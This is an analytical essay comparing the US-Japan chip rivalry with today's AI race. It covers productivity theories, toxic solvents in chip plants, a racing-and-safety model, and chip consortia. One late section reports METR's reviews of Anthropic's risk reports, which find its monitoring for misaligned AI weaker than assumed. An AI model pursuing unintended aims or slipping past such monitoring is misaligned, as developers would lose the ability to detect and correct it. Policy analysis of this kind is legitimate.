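In the industries that made computers and related equipment, productivity growth accelerated about as much in Japan as in the United States, but the two countries diverged in the industries that used the equipment. Ding attributes the divergence to training. American universities awarded more than three times as many undergraduate computer science degrees in 1989 as in 1979, while Japan's education ministry tightly controlled universities and slowed the growth of computer science there.

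He also uses estimates from *Going Soft*, by Arora, Branstetter and Drev, which counts new computing graduates together with immigrants entering the field. By this count, the United States added 68 percent more people than Japan in 1995 and nearly three times as many in 2001. But it had more than twice Japan's population, so per resident it added about a fifth fewer than Japan in 1995 and about a third more in 2001. The American advantage in training was therefore clear by 2001 but doubtful in 1995, when the productivity gap began to widen.

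Japan's slump is the most serious problem for Ding's argument, because it could have produced the same pattern. Japanese shops, banks and other services sold mostly to Japanese customers, who were spending less, while electronics makers could export. Service firms with falling sales had little reason to buy computers, so slow computerisation may have been partly a result of the slump. Ding cites a study that adjusted for the business cycle and still found that Japan's productivity picked up after 2000 as more industries adopted computers. The study supports his argument, but it doesn't show how fast those industries would have adopted computers without the crash.

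Ding accepts that the Japanese case gives his theory only "muted" support, since a country might fail to overtake another for many reasons. The case is stronger evidence against the older theory, because Japan did what that theory required but did not become the leading economy. Neither theory explains the recovery in chips, which happened roughly three years before American productivity took off.

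### Frey's case for competition

The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey thinks that close coordination between firms, banks and government works well for catching up but badly for inventing something new. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), he describes how Japanese manufacturers bought shares in their suppliers and shared knowledge with them, which American antitrust law discouraged. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones. About two-thirds of Japanese research went into better ways of making things, the reverse of the American pattern. Robert Noyce made a similar point to Hutcheson, comparing the chip business to driving in fog, where Japan had only to "follow the taillights of the car ahead".

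By the 1990s the most valuable new products were software, and nobody yet knew which ones would succeed. Frey credits start-ups such as Apple and Microsoft, and says antitrust law gave them room by making IBM sell software separately from hardware and by breaking up AT&T. Japanese research spending was 40 percent more productive than American spending in generating information technology patents in the 1980s, but American spending was 60 percent more productive in the 1990s, according to ITIF (2014), a Washington think tank summarising research by Arora and colleagues. Japan also produced few new companies. In 2004 all of its more than 50 electronics firms with revenues above $1 billion dated from before 1968.

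In a second essay, *How America outcompeted Japan*, Frey (2025) draws a lesson for the rivalry with China. He argues that the United States won by staying open to competition and spreading its supply chains around the world, without "building tariff walls or propping up national champions". He therefore objects to the Trump administration's deals with single companies, such as its 15 percent cut of some chip sales to China.

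The United States used tariffs and subsidies against Japan, but Frey can fairly reply that they were small. South Korea and Taiwan are harder for him to explain. The firms that took the memory and manufacturing business from Japan came from countries with large industrial policies, and Samsung belonged to a conglomerate at least as sprawling as its Japanese rivals. Frey could say that these firms were catching up, and he thinks coordination helps with that. But TSMC and Samsung went on to reach the frontier, and Intel is the only other company that can make the most advanced chips on a commercial scale. His argument therefore fits software better than manufacturing.

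His argument about AI soon became dated. In 2025 he argued that breakthroughs would come more from many small experiments than from ever larger models, citing large language models' scores of about 5 percent on ARC, a reasoning test. In May 2026, The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, so concentrated research can evidently produce original results.

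Frey also said that Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI controlled about 70 percent of the commercial market for language models. Anthropic, founded in 2021, has since become one of the leading developers, which supports his view that new companies matter. But it relied on billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, which are among the large companies he worries about.

### The lists of critical technologies

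As Japan advanced, American officials and industry groups drew up dozens of lists of technologies that they thought the country must not lose. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) found that their writers mostly asked whether a technology was important and seldom asked whether it needed the government's help. A panel set up in 1990 to answer this question for the whole federal government had no criteria and left the choice to its 13 members.

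Ding and Dafoe propose a formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance means economic or military value. An externality is a benefit or cost that falls on outsiders, so private firms or single branches of the military will not take enough account of it. Nationalisation means how much of that benefit or cost stays within one country.

The factors are multiplied, so a low score on one pulls down the whole result. Suppose an official scores each factor from 0 to 1. A discovery in basic medicine might score 0.9 for importance and 0.9 for externality, but only 0.1 for nationalisation because doctors everywhere can use it, which gives it a strategic level of about 0.08. A machine that scores 0.5 on all three has a higher strategic level, 0.125. The medical discovery may still deserve public money, but not as a way to beat a rival.

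Ding and Dafoe describe three sources of such externalities:

- **Cumulative:** early leaders gain an advantage that newcomers struggle to overcome, as with aircraft engines.
- **Infrastructure:** the technology improves many other industries, as railways did.
- **Dependency:** a few suppliers could cut off something essential, as Britain's blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates in the First World War.

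Chips have all three, which helps explain why people argued about them so much.

Loose definitions made the threat from Japan look larger. In 1986 the Commerce Department reported a $2.6 billion trade deficit in high-tech industries, and officials responded by creating new councils and commissions. The department had counted everything a high-tech industry sold, so its computer category included cash registers and weighing scales. For 1985 to 1988, this method gave a deficit of $17 billion, while counting only high-tech products gave a surplus of $3.5 billion. This is good evidence that fear can drive policy whether or not it is accurate, although in this case the policy response was mostly limited to forming committees.

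Officials also missed real dangers. In November 1988 Avtex, the only maker of a rayon fibre needed for missiles and rockets, announced it was closing. The Pentagon had not planned for this, and the government had to negotiate a deal to keep the company open.

The Pentagon's neglect of software did more harm. It put software on its 1990 list of 20 essential technologies, but its weapons used some 400 programming languages and variants. It tried to make everyone use a new language called Ada, but gave the office in charge of this no more than $7 million a year. The armed services resisted, and the air force sent nobody to a meeting about common standards. One Pentagon executive later admitted that adopting any existing language would have worked better, since commercial software was improving much faster.

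Ding and Dafoe picked these examples with hindsight, and they present the case as an illustration of their formula, not a test of it. Under their framework, officials can still argue that a favoured industry has large externalities, as the chipmakers did, but they must say what the externality is.

### Spreading AI or reaching the frontier first

Ding and Dafoe think AI is strategic mainly because it can improve so many industries, and that officials pay too much attention to who controls the chips. On that view, how widely countries adopt AI matters as much as the gap between the best models.

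About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, more than 60 percent do. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), Gallup found that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37 percent. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth surged about eight years later. A similar delay with AI would fit Ding's theory.

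Chinese business use is harder to compare. In a 2024 survey of managers in several countries, the software company SAS found that 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65 percent of American ones, though more American organisations had fully implemented it (24 percent against 19). But the Census Bureau found at the time that only about 5 percent of American businesses used AI. SAS surveyed a much narrower group, so its figure for China is probably a poor guide to ordinary Chinese firms.

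In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, launched a plan called "AI Plus", which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 percent use by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Officials could meet much of these targets with new phones that have an AI assistant. Frey describes how Chinese officials who had to raise patent counts flooded the registries with low-value filings, and adoption targets give officials the same incentive. China has also funded frontier research through a state AI fund of about $8 billion, announced in January 2025, and a much larger fund for chips.

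American policy leans more towards the frontier, through export controls, quick approval of data centres and the Genesis Mission. But in its Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called slow adoption, especially by large, established organisations, the main bottleneck, and proposed test sites where companies could try out AI under lighter rules.

If Ding is right that widespread adoption depends on training engineers, US immigration policy works against it. The American lead in software workers around 2001 depended partly on immigrants with H-1B visas for skilled work. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on most new applications for these visas, initially for a year. However, AI may make such workers less scarce, because coding agents can now do some of the routine programming that held back the spread of computers in Japan. Ding's comparison with the 1990s would then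 overstate the need to train engineers, though firms would still have to reorganise their work.

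## Chemical hazards in chip plants

American chip factories used large amounts of toxic chemicals throughout the years when American firms lost the lead to Japan and won it back. Solvents leaked from some of the factories into California's drinking water, and solvents used inside them probably caused miscarriages among the women who made the chips. These factories offer the chip rivalry's best test of the claim that competing for the lead crowds out safety. If the claim is right, American firms should have taken fewer precautions as Japan caught up, and more after they regained the lead.

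### A model of racing and safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) expressed the claim mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report that a journal published in 2016. They had AI in mind but intended the model to cover any race in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Suppose two teams are building the same powerful machine. Each has a capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the higher score finishes first. The winner's machine works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and the other team's success at 1 − e, where e measures its hostility. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks the other team's success is as bad as a disaster.

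Now suppose each team knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can win only by going below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the trailing team. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), because the leader's machine works with probability s. The trailing team therefore holds back as long as:

s(1 − e) ≥ s − D

which simplifies to:

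s ≤ D/e

The leader wants to win with as much safety as possible, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, capped at 1. The paper gives the same rule with only a sentence or two of explanation.

With a lead of 0.2 and a hostility of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. The leader cannot take more care than this without risking being overtaken. If it chose 0.6, the trailing team would expect 0.3 from holding back and nearly 0.4 from cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, so it would cut, and the leader would have to cut in turn. The cuts stop when the leader reaches 0.4 and the trailing team 0.2, because the trailing team then expects 0.2 whether it holds back or cuts further. Halving the lead or doubling the hostility would halve the leader's safety.

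D/e is the best outcome the race can settle on. If the teams had already cut to 0.3 and 0.1, neither would gain by changing course alone, so they could get stuck there. Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams start out careful and cut a little at a time, which brings them to D/e first.

They also found, to their surprise, that the race is more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. If two teams with a hostility of 0.5 have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and neither team knows either capability, both take full precautions. If each knows both capabilities, the average chance of disaster is about 42 percent, by the paper's formula. Chipmakers knew a good deal about each other because market research firms published their sales.

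The model fits chipmaking only loosely. The chip race had no finish line, and leaking solvents mostly hurt workers and neighbours, whereas a disaster in the model hurts the winner too. A chipmaker therefore had even less reason to be careful than a team in the model, unless courts or officials made it pay for the harm.

### Leaking solvents in Silicon Valley

American chipmakers were careless with chemicals long before they worried about Japan. *From Clean Rooms to Dirty Water* (Lécuyer, 2017) describes how the industry promoted itself as clean, so cities let it build across the street from houses. Yet making chips in Silicon Valley in 1980 took roughly two million gallons of acid and over 500,000 gallons of solvent. From the mid-1950s to the late 1970s, when American firms dominated the world market, most managers gave workers little training and relied on smell to detect leaks. Firms also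 poured acids and solvents into the sewers.

Some public rules made the hazards worse. A fire code from 1939 made firms bury tanks of flammable solvents, where nobody could see them leak. Cities such as Sunnyvale did not want the plants to look industrial, so they required high walls around the roofs to hide the chimneys. The walls trapped fumes beside the air intakes, and the ventilation system blew them back into the plant.

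The pressure for change came from the labour movement. The lawyer Amanda Hawes, the former public health worker Robin Baker and the union activist Patricia Lamborn thought fear of chemicals might persuade workers to join unions when promises about pay had not. In 1979 they took up the case of three technicians at Signetics who had become so sensitive to fumes that they refused to work in their laboratory. Managers had been sending the women through the plant to see whether they could sense chemicals in the air. A local reporter, Susan Yoachum, wrote about the case, and other workers began to sue. Sunnyvale's fire department found more than 900 fire code violations at Signetics, and its chief threatened to close six plants.

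The companies responded with real improvements, hiring safety engineers, training workers, putting gas pipes inside second pipes and installing sensors to test the air. New workers' compensation claims at Signetics fell from 870 in 1979 to 108 in 1983. The industry also began recording acid burns as accidents instead of illnesses, which sharply lowered its official illness rate. The compensation figures are better evidence of improvement because relabelling injuries alone could not lower them, though a clinic that several chipmakers had set up was known for discouraging claims.

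Safety managers from Intel, Fairchild and the disk-drive maker Memorex formed a group to share what they had learned. "We are not in competition on health and safety issues," Intel's Ed Sawicki told a reporter in 1980. In the model, every precaution reduces a team's lead. Sawicki evidently thought that most precautions in a chip plant would reduce a company's lead very little, and that the real waste was in companies developing the same precautions separately.

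In the autumn of 1981 Fairchild's safety director found that a waste-solvent tank at the company's plant in south San Jose was empty. The chemicals had eaten through its fibreglass walls, and more than 55,000 gallons of solvent had leaked out over at least a year and a half. Some of it had reached a drinking-water well. Lorraine Ross, who lived across the street and had recently had a baby with a heart defect, organised her neighbours. In 1985 the state health department reported that miscarriages and birth defects were three times as common in the neighbourhood as in California as a whole. This did not prove that the leak was the cause. The companies settled the residents' lawsuit in 1986.

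By July 1983 the regional water board had found more than 250 buried solvent tanks, and the soil or groundwater around three-quarters of them was contaminated. City councils then required leak monitors and a second container around new tanks, and the state did the same in 1984. In October 1984, the same month Reagan signed the antitrust law for research ventures, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed 19 Silicon Valley sites for Superfund, its programme for the country's worst toxic sites. The number eventually reached 29, more than in any other region.

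These rules came at a bad time for the industry. Lécuyer estimates that Silicon Valley's companies spent $70 million on the leaks between January 1982 and July 1984, while they were losing the market for 64K memory chips to Japan. Fairchild alone had spent $25 million by 1986, or $4 million or $5 million a year. Lécuyer thinks this was enough to hurt its results seriously, but Fairchild lost $93 million in 1986, so the clean-up was a small part of its troubles.

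Lécuyer gives no example of a company citing Japan as a reason to avoid a safety rule, although the industry did resist some rules. It opposed protecting employees who reported leaks and requiring companies to tell cities which chemicals they stored. City councils adopted neither measure. In 1979 twenty-five companies asked the federal workplace safety agency to stop funding Baker's research on chemicals. The agency refused, then cancelled the grant within three months of Reagan's inauguration. The companies had complained that the money was paying for union organising. Managers did argue that unions would make their firms less competitive, but they had been fighting unions since the early 1960s, when Japan was no threat.

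### Miscarriages among chip workers

In 1984 a safety officer at the computer maker Digital Equipment told Harris Pastides, a University of Massachusetts epidemiologist, about several miscarriages at the company's chip plant in Hudson, Massachusetts. Digital agreed to pay for a study (Simpson, 2017, *American Chipmakers Had a Toxic Problem. Then They Outsourced It*). By late 1986 Pastides had found that women in production were miscarrying at about twice the expected rate. Digital shared the results with its workers and the Semiconductor Industry Association that November, and then with the public, as the chip industry's worst slump was ending.

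The study covered only 34 pregnancies among the highest-risk production workers. About 35 percent ended in miscarriage, compared with 18 percent for women outside production, so the alarm rested on roughly 12 miscarriages instead of an expected six. Ellen Silbergeld, a toxicologist at the Environmental Defense Fund, pointed out that nobody had checked the reported miscarriages against medical records, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Digital's worker-health study*. Women who worried about chemicals might also have remembered early miscarriages better than office workers did.

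The Semiconductor Industry Association paid for a much larger study to check Pastides' findings. It cost $3.8 million, according to UC Davis' *Miscarriages Tied to Making Computer Chips*, and university researchers designed and ran it independently. *Association of Spontaneous Abortion and Other Reproductive Effects With Work* (Schenker, Gold and colleagues, 1995) summarises the results from 14 companies, which employed about a fifth of the industry's American workers.

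The researchers measured miscarriages in two ways. They interviewed 904 women who had become pregnant while working at one of the companies between 1986 and 1989, including women who had since left, and checked reported miscarriages against medical records. This gave them many pregnancies to study but relied partly on memory. They also tested the urine of about 400 women every day, which detected pregnancies the women might not yet have known about. This method did not rely on memory, but it yielded only 53 pregnancies. The team judged each woman's exposure to chemicals from her answers and from inspections of the plants.

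The table compares women who worked in fabs, the rooms where companies make chips, with other women at the same companies. A relative risk of 1.43 means that if 10 in 100 pregnancies among the other women ended in miscarriage, about 14 in 100 would among the fab workers. The 95 percent confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The figures from Johns Hopkins University's separate study of IBM workers are odds ratios, which tend to be a little higher than relative risks.

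| Study | Pregnancies | Risk for fab workers relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry study, interviews | About 890 | 1.43 | 0.95–2.09 |
| Industry study, daily tests | 53 | 1.25 | 0.63–1.76 |
| IBM, interviews | 1,174 | 1.4 | 0.9–1.9 |
| IBM, daily tests | 92 | 1.3 | 0.9–2.0 |

All four intervals include 1, so any one of these results could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain why all four estimates point in the same direction and are nearly the same size. The IBM interviews deserve the least weight because only 25 percent of the former employees took part.

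The strongest evidence on miscarriage concerns particular chemicals. Chipmakers coat silicon with photoresist, a light-sensitive film used to print circuit patterns, and in the 1980s its main solvents were ethylene-based glycol ethers. Women with any exposure to photoresist chemicals had a relative risk of miscarriage of 1.35, and those with higher exposure had a relative risk of 2.18 (confidence interval 1.30 to 3.40). Among the 33 women with the highest exposure, 10 miscarried. Fab workers who handled neither photoresist chemicals nor a fluoride mixture used for etching had about the same risk as women outside the fabs (relative risk 0.98). The risk therefore seems to come from specific chemicals rather than fab work in general.

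Schenker and colleagues concluded that glycol ethers were probably a cause, partly because these solvents also harmed fetuses in several animal species. Stress may explain some of the other miscarriages. Women who described their work as extremely stressful had a relative risk of 2.18, and stress was more common inside the fabs. The fluoride finding is weaker because the daily tests did not support it.

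The measured levels of these chemicals in the air were well below the legal limits. The researchers suspected that the solvents were getting through the workers' skin, and perhaps through their gloves. A company could therefore have obeyed the rules and still harmed its workers, and tighter enforcement would not have helped.

### How long firms took to drop glycol ethers

In 1983 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the federal body that studies workplace hazards, published a bulletin on glycol ethers. Schenker and colleagues cite its evidence that fetal deaths rose in animals exposed to less than the legal limit for workers. Digital announced its results in 1986. According to Simpson, American companies pledged in about 1992 to stop using the chemicals, about nine years after the bulletin. In 1995 Schenker and colleagues were still urging companies to review their practices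 and reduce exposure.

The nine-year delay came when American firms were most afraid of Japan. A company that changes its photoresist has to retest its manufacturing process, which it might well put off during a price war. But neither Simpson's account nor Schenker's mentions a company that put off the change because of Japan, and chipmakers who attacked the Digital study could point to real weaknesses in it. The companies also made their pledge before the industry's own study came out. Scientific doubt probably explains some of the delay between 1986 and 1992. It is a weaker excuse for the three years after 1983, when the animal results were already public and companies could at least have kept pregnant women away from the solvents.

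### Ten million dollars for a cleaner chip

Sematech, the chipmakers' research consortium, needed Congress to renew its federal money in 1992. The Campaign for Responsible Technology, a coalition of community, labour and environmental groups, used the occasion to ask Congress to make pollution prevention one of Sematech's official goals. The campaign's coordinator, Rand Wilson, used the fear of Japan to argue for safety. He said a non-toxic chip was "the thing that's going to make the US competitive", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Getting Silicon Valley Behind a Green Chip*.

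Sematech was already doing some of this work. It had shown how to purify and reuse acid, and had replaced arsine, a poisonous gas, with solid arsenic in some processes. But it never sent the campaigners the list of hazardous substances they had asked for, and for several months in 1991 it alternated between refusing to talk to them and inviting them to talk. LSI Logic's decision to leave Sematech may have helped the campaigners, because a weakened Sematech needed more supporters in Congress.

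The campaigners successfully lobbied Representative Ron Dellums, a California Democrat. Paterson (1993), in *High-Risk High-Tech*, reports that Congress authorised $10 million in Sematech's budget, about a tenth of a year's federal support, for research on an environmentally benign chip, and required Sematech to consult environmental and labour groups about how to spend it. The campaigners had much less success with individual companies. They asked chipmakers to match the money and respect workers' right to organise, and Paterson describes the replies as a mixture of reluctant talk and refusal.

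This was a modest sum, but it is evidence that a race can leave room for safety. The chipmakers had founded Sematech to regain the lead from Japan, and because it relied on public money, Congress could attach conditions.

### Moving production to Asia

American chipmakers moved some of these hazards abroad along with much of their production. According to the Pacific Studies Center, a California research group that helped to expose the industry's pollution, this began in the 1960s, when companies sent chip assembly and testing to East Asia, where labour was cheaper and most of the workers were women. Later, some American firms kept design at home and paid factories in Taiwan and South Korea to make the chips.

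Simpson found that the companies that had promised to give up the dangerous chemicals did not make sure their Asian suppliers did the same. Falling injury rates in American plants therefore overstate how much safer it became to make American chips. Lower costs probably drew production to Asia, and assembly had begun to move well before Japan was a serious rival, so this is weak evidence about racing. It does show that a national safety rule can shift a hazard abroad when companies can buy the same product from places without the rule.

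### Does the timing fit the model?

If the model applied directly, safety would have been high in the 1970s, poor in the late 1980s and better after 1992, but the record only partly matches this.

| Period | American position against Japan | Safety in American plants |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1950s to 1978 | Far ahead | Little training; firms poured solvents into sewers and buried them in unmonitored tanks |
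| 1979–84 | Lead shrinking | Safety departments, air sensors, a survey of leaks and new rules for tanks |
| 1985–91 | Level or behind | Two large health studies begin, but glycol ethers stay in use |
| 1992–95 | Ahead again | Pledge to drop glycol ethers; $10 million for cleaner chips |

The first two rows contradict the model. Firms were most careless when they were furthest ahead, and they improved as Japan caught up. The last two rows fit it better, since the delay over glycol ethers coincided with the worst years of the rivalry. But the first results of the IBM study also came out in 1992, so new evidence could explain the timing just as well.

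Competition between American firms may have affected chemical safety more than competition with Japan did. Lécuyer attributes much of the early negligence to managers who wanted to grow fast and sell shares, and their closest rivals were other companies in the same valley. He found that even in the 1980s, National Semiconductor and Monolithic Memories put production ahead of safety more often than Intel and Signetics did. All four faced the same Japanese competition, so that competition cannot explain the difference between them.

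Outside pressure explains the improvements better than the size of anyone's lead. Companies acted when workers sued, unions recruited, newspapers investigated and fire chiefs threatened to close plants. Armstrong and colleagues left such pressure out of their model, which describes unregulated teams.

### AI safety promises that depend on rivals

AI companies, unlike the chipmakers, have stated in writing that competition can affect their precautions. OpenAI did so in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how it tests and releases dangerous models. Under the revised policy, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that withholding a dangerous model prevents less harm once people can get a similar one elsewhere. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed,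 announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

Anthropic made a larger change. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, as GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It replaced this promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from more ambitious measures that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

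Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on every developer. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that an executive told TIME magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

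In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. It could not tell whether its models had crossed some of its own thresholds. For instance, the models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they could help someone make a weapon. One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards, since the research organisation RAND had judged that nobody could yet protect a model from the most capable state hackers. Politicians had also turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. This last reason ties the decision to the national race, although the policy refers to competitors in general and does not name China.

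Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else in building a highly capable model, and this promise ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can show their own models are safe. The first promise is close to the rule in the race model, in which the leader can take full precautions only if its lead is large enough.

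The model also helps to test Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. In the earlier example, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the trailing team's is 0.2. If the leader raises its safety to 1 and the other team changes nothing, the other team wins and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 percent, as Anthropic fears. But the other team could then raise its own safety to just under 0.8 and still win, and it would want to, because a disaster would hurt it too. That would lower the chance of disaster to about 20 percent. Armstrong and colleagues do not work through this case, but it follows from their assumptions.

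A unilateral pause therefore makes things worse only if rivals do not use the time to be more careful. With several developers close together, they probably would not use much of it that way, because each would still be racing the others. This makes Anthropic's argument reasonable but its remaining promises weak. With Chinese models so close behind, Anthropic would struggle to show either that nobody else would soon catch up or that every competitor was careful.

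Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, includes a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous in his list of abandoned commitments. Defenders replied that the early commitments were mainly meant to lead to regulation. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter accepted that an early description of such commitments had not explicitly promised a unilateral pause, but thought it would be strange to promise a delay that lapsed whenever others refused to delay. This seems right, because a promise that holds only when competitors cooperate does little to restrain a company in a race, when restraint matters most.

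Anthropic has since softened its position slightly, though the company would still decide whether to pause. In an April 2026 revision, it added that it might pause in other situations too, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer.

### METR's reviews

Instead of making firm promises to pause, Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and has outsiders review it. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models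 were not yet capable enough. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume. If limited capability keeps the models safe, that protection will shrink as they improve, and Anthropic has given up its promise to stop at that point.

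The review was itself limited because Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much better access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered AI that speeds up AI research. In the review, published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had revised that threshold on 8 July. Under the revision, the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress in AI stayed steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic said the threshold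 should mark the start of runaway improvement. That is a sensible aim, but the company was deciding what counted as a warning while its own models were close to triggering one.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, without waiting for competitors to do the same. This is a real commitment, and it would delay Anthropic much less than a pause would. Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives. The last objection is the most serious. Signetics could not withdraw the authority of Sunnyvale's fire chief, who could threaten to shut its plants no matter how close its Japanese competitors were.

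## Joint research and emission limits among former rivals

Late in 1986, a few months after the United States and Japan signed the chip agreement, Motorola and Toshiba agreed to trade technology. Motorola had given up making DRAMs and wanted Toshiba's memory designs, and Toshiba wanted Motorola's microprocessors. They set up a joint factory in Japan in 1987, the same year that members of Congress tried to ban Toshiba's products. Texas Instruments and Hitachi began developing a 16-megabit DRAM together in 1988, and IBM, Toshiba and Siemens did the same with a 256-megabit chip in 1992.

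These alliances are evidence against the claim that pursuing primacy crowds out cooperation, at least between companies. Each involved two or three firms that had something to offer each other. Industry-wide cooperation came only after American firms had regained the lead.

### The 300-millimetre wafer

Chipmakers print many copies of a circuit on a round slice of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut them apart. In the mid-1990s the largest wafers in use were 200 millimetres across, and companies wanted to move to 300. The larger wafer has 2.25 times the area but holds about 2.6 times as many chips, because a smaller share of it is wasted at the curved edge.

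The change meant redesigning nearly every machine in a chip factory. Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, estimated that developing the new tools would cost more than $10 billion, compared with about $1 billion for the 200-millimetre tools in the early 1980s. Intel had led an earlier change of wafer size, and IBM had led the next. Each paid toolmakers to develop machines and promised to buy them, and both later decided that going first had cost more than it was worth. Intel took two years longer than planned to reach full production, and a former IBM engineer called his company's change a "fiasco". Competitors had gained much of the benefit of the leader's spending, so this time no company wanted to lead.

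In late 1995 Sematech set up the International 300mm Initiative, its first project with foreign members. Six American chipmakers joined, along with three from Europe, three from South Korea and TSMC from Taiwan. Each paid about $2 million for the first 18 months. Early plans had mentioned as much as $100 million a year, but the companies wanted something cheaper. The initiative set standards and tested toolmakers' prototypes, while the toolmakers paid for development.

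Sematech also invited Japanese chipmakers to join, according to Dunn's *Globalization to be reality at SEMATECH* (1998). The ten largest discussed joining but instead formed their own consortium, Selete, in early 1996. They committed about $280 million over five years, nearly three times as much per member each year as the American-led group. Japanese firms were losing memory sales to South Korea and Taiwan, and they hoped to get ahead on the new wafers. MITI gave about $100 million in one year to a sister consortium, ASET, which did more advanced research.

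Ham and colleagues observe that Japan's VLSI project, Sematech and the Japanese consortia of 1996 all began when a country's chipmakers felt they were in trouble together. This is good evidence that perceived decline leads to industrial policy, because Japan reacted in the 1990s much as the United States had in the 1980s. It also suggests that a country's firms are more willing to open their projects to foreigners when they are ahead.

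The two consortia cooperated on standards. Chipmakers had used ten incompatible systems for carrying 200-millimetre wafers around a factory, and both consortia agreed to accept only two for the new size. Canon, a Japanese toolmaker, sent a lithography machine to the American-led group for testing. But the consortia had difficulty sharing test results, partly because the American-led group checked how a machine performed a single step, while Selete ran several steps in sequence with a fixed recipe.

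Their timetable failed. In November 1997 chipmakers expected seven trial production lines to open in 1998 and large-scale production to start in 2000. Then the chip market slumped, a financial crisis hit Asia, and engineers found ways to fit more chips on the old wafers. By the summer of 1998 there were no trial lines, and companies had put off large-scale production until 2002. Toolmakers had already spent an estimated $4 billion. Those that had kept to the schedule suffered most, because nobody was ready to buy their machines. Ham and colleagues concluded that companies that plan together can also make the same mistakes.

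### The World Semiconductor Council and International Sematech

The chip trade agreement expired at the end of July 1996. Foreign firms had by then passed a 20 percent share of Japan's chip market, and the Japanese government saw no reason to renew the agreement. American and Japanese chipmakers agreed instead to create the World Semiconductor Council, where national industry associations meet every year and send recommendations to their governments. According to EPA's *International Activities*, the council's job was to address market access and promote cooperation on trade and the environment.

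The council admitted an association only if its government had abolished tariffs on chips or had a plan to do so quickly, according to Bartos, Lieberman and Burton's *Estimating the Impact of Migration to Asian Foundry Production*. A group that required free trade had replaced managed trade between two countries. By 1999 the council's members were the associations of the United States, Japan, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies had more than 90 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity.

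In April 1998 Sematech opened a subsidiary, International Sematech, with a budget of about $80 million. Sematech's ten American members joined, along with Hyundai, Philips, Siemens, TSMC and the French-Italian company SGS-Thomson. Samsung and LG left because the Asian crisis had drained their finances, but Samsung remained a client of Selete.

This time Sematech did not invite Japanese companies. Ham and colleagues think that admitting them might have been politically impossible, since Congress had funded Sematech to help American firms compete against them. Tech Monitor reported Sematech's explanation that it was already taking in as many partners as it could manage. Sematech's president, Mark Melliar-Smith, also pointed out that the foreign companies that had joined tended to buy American tools. They therefore brought American toolmakers new customers, which Japanese members might not have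 done.

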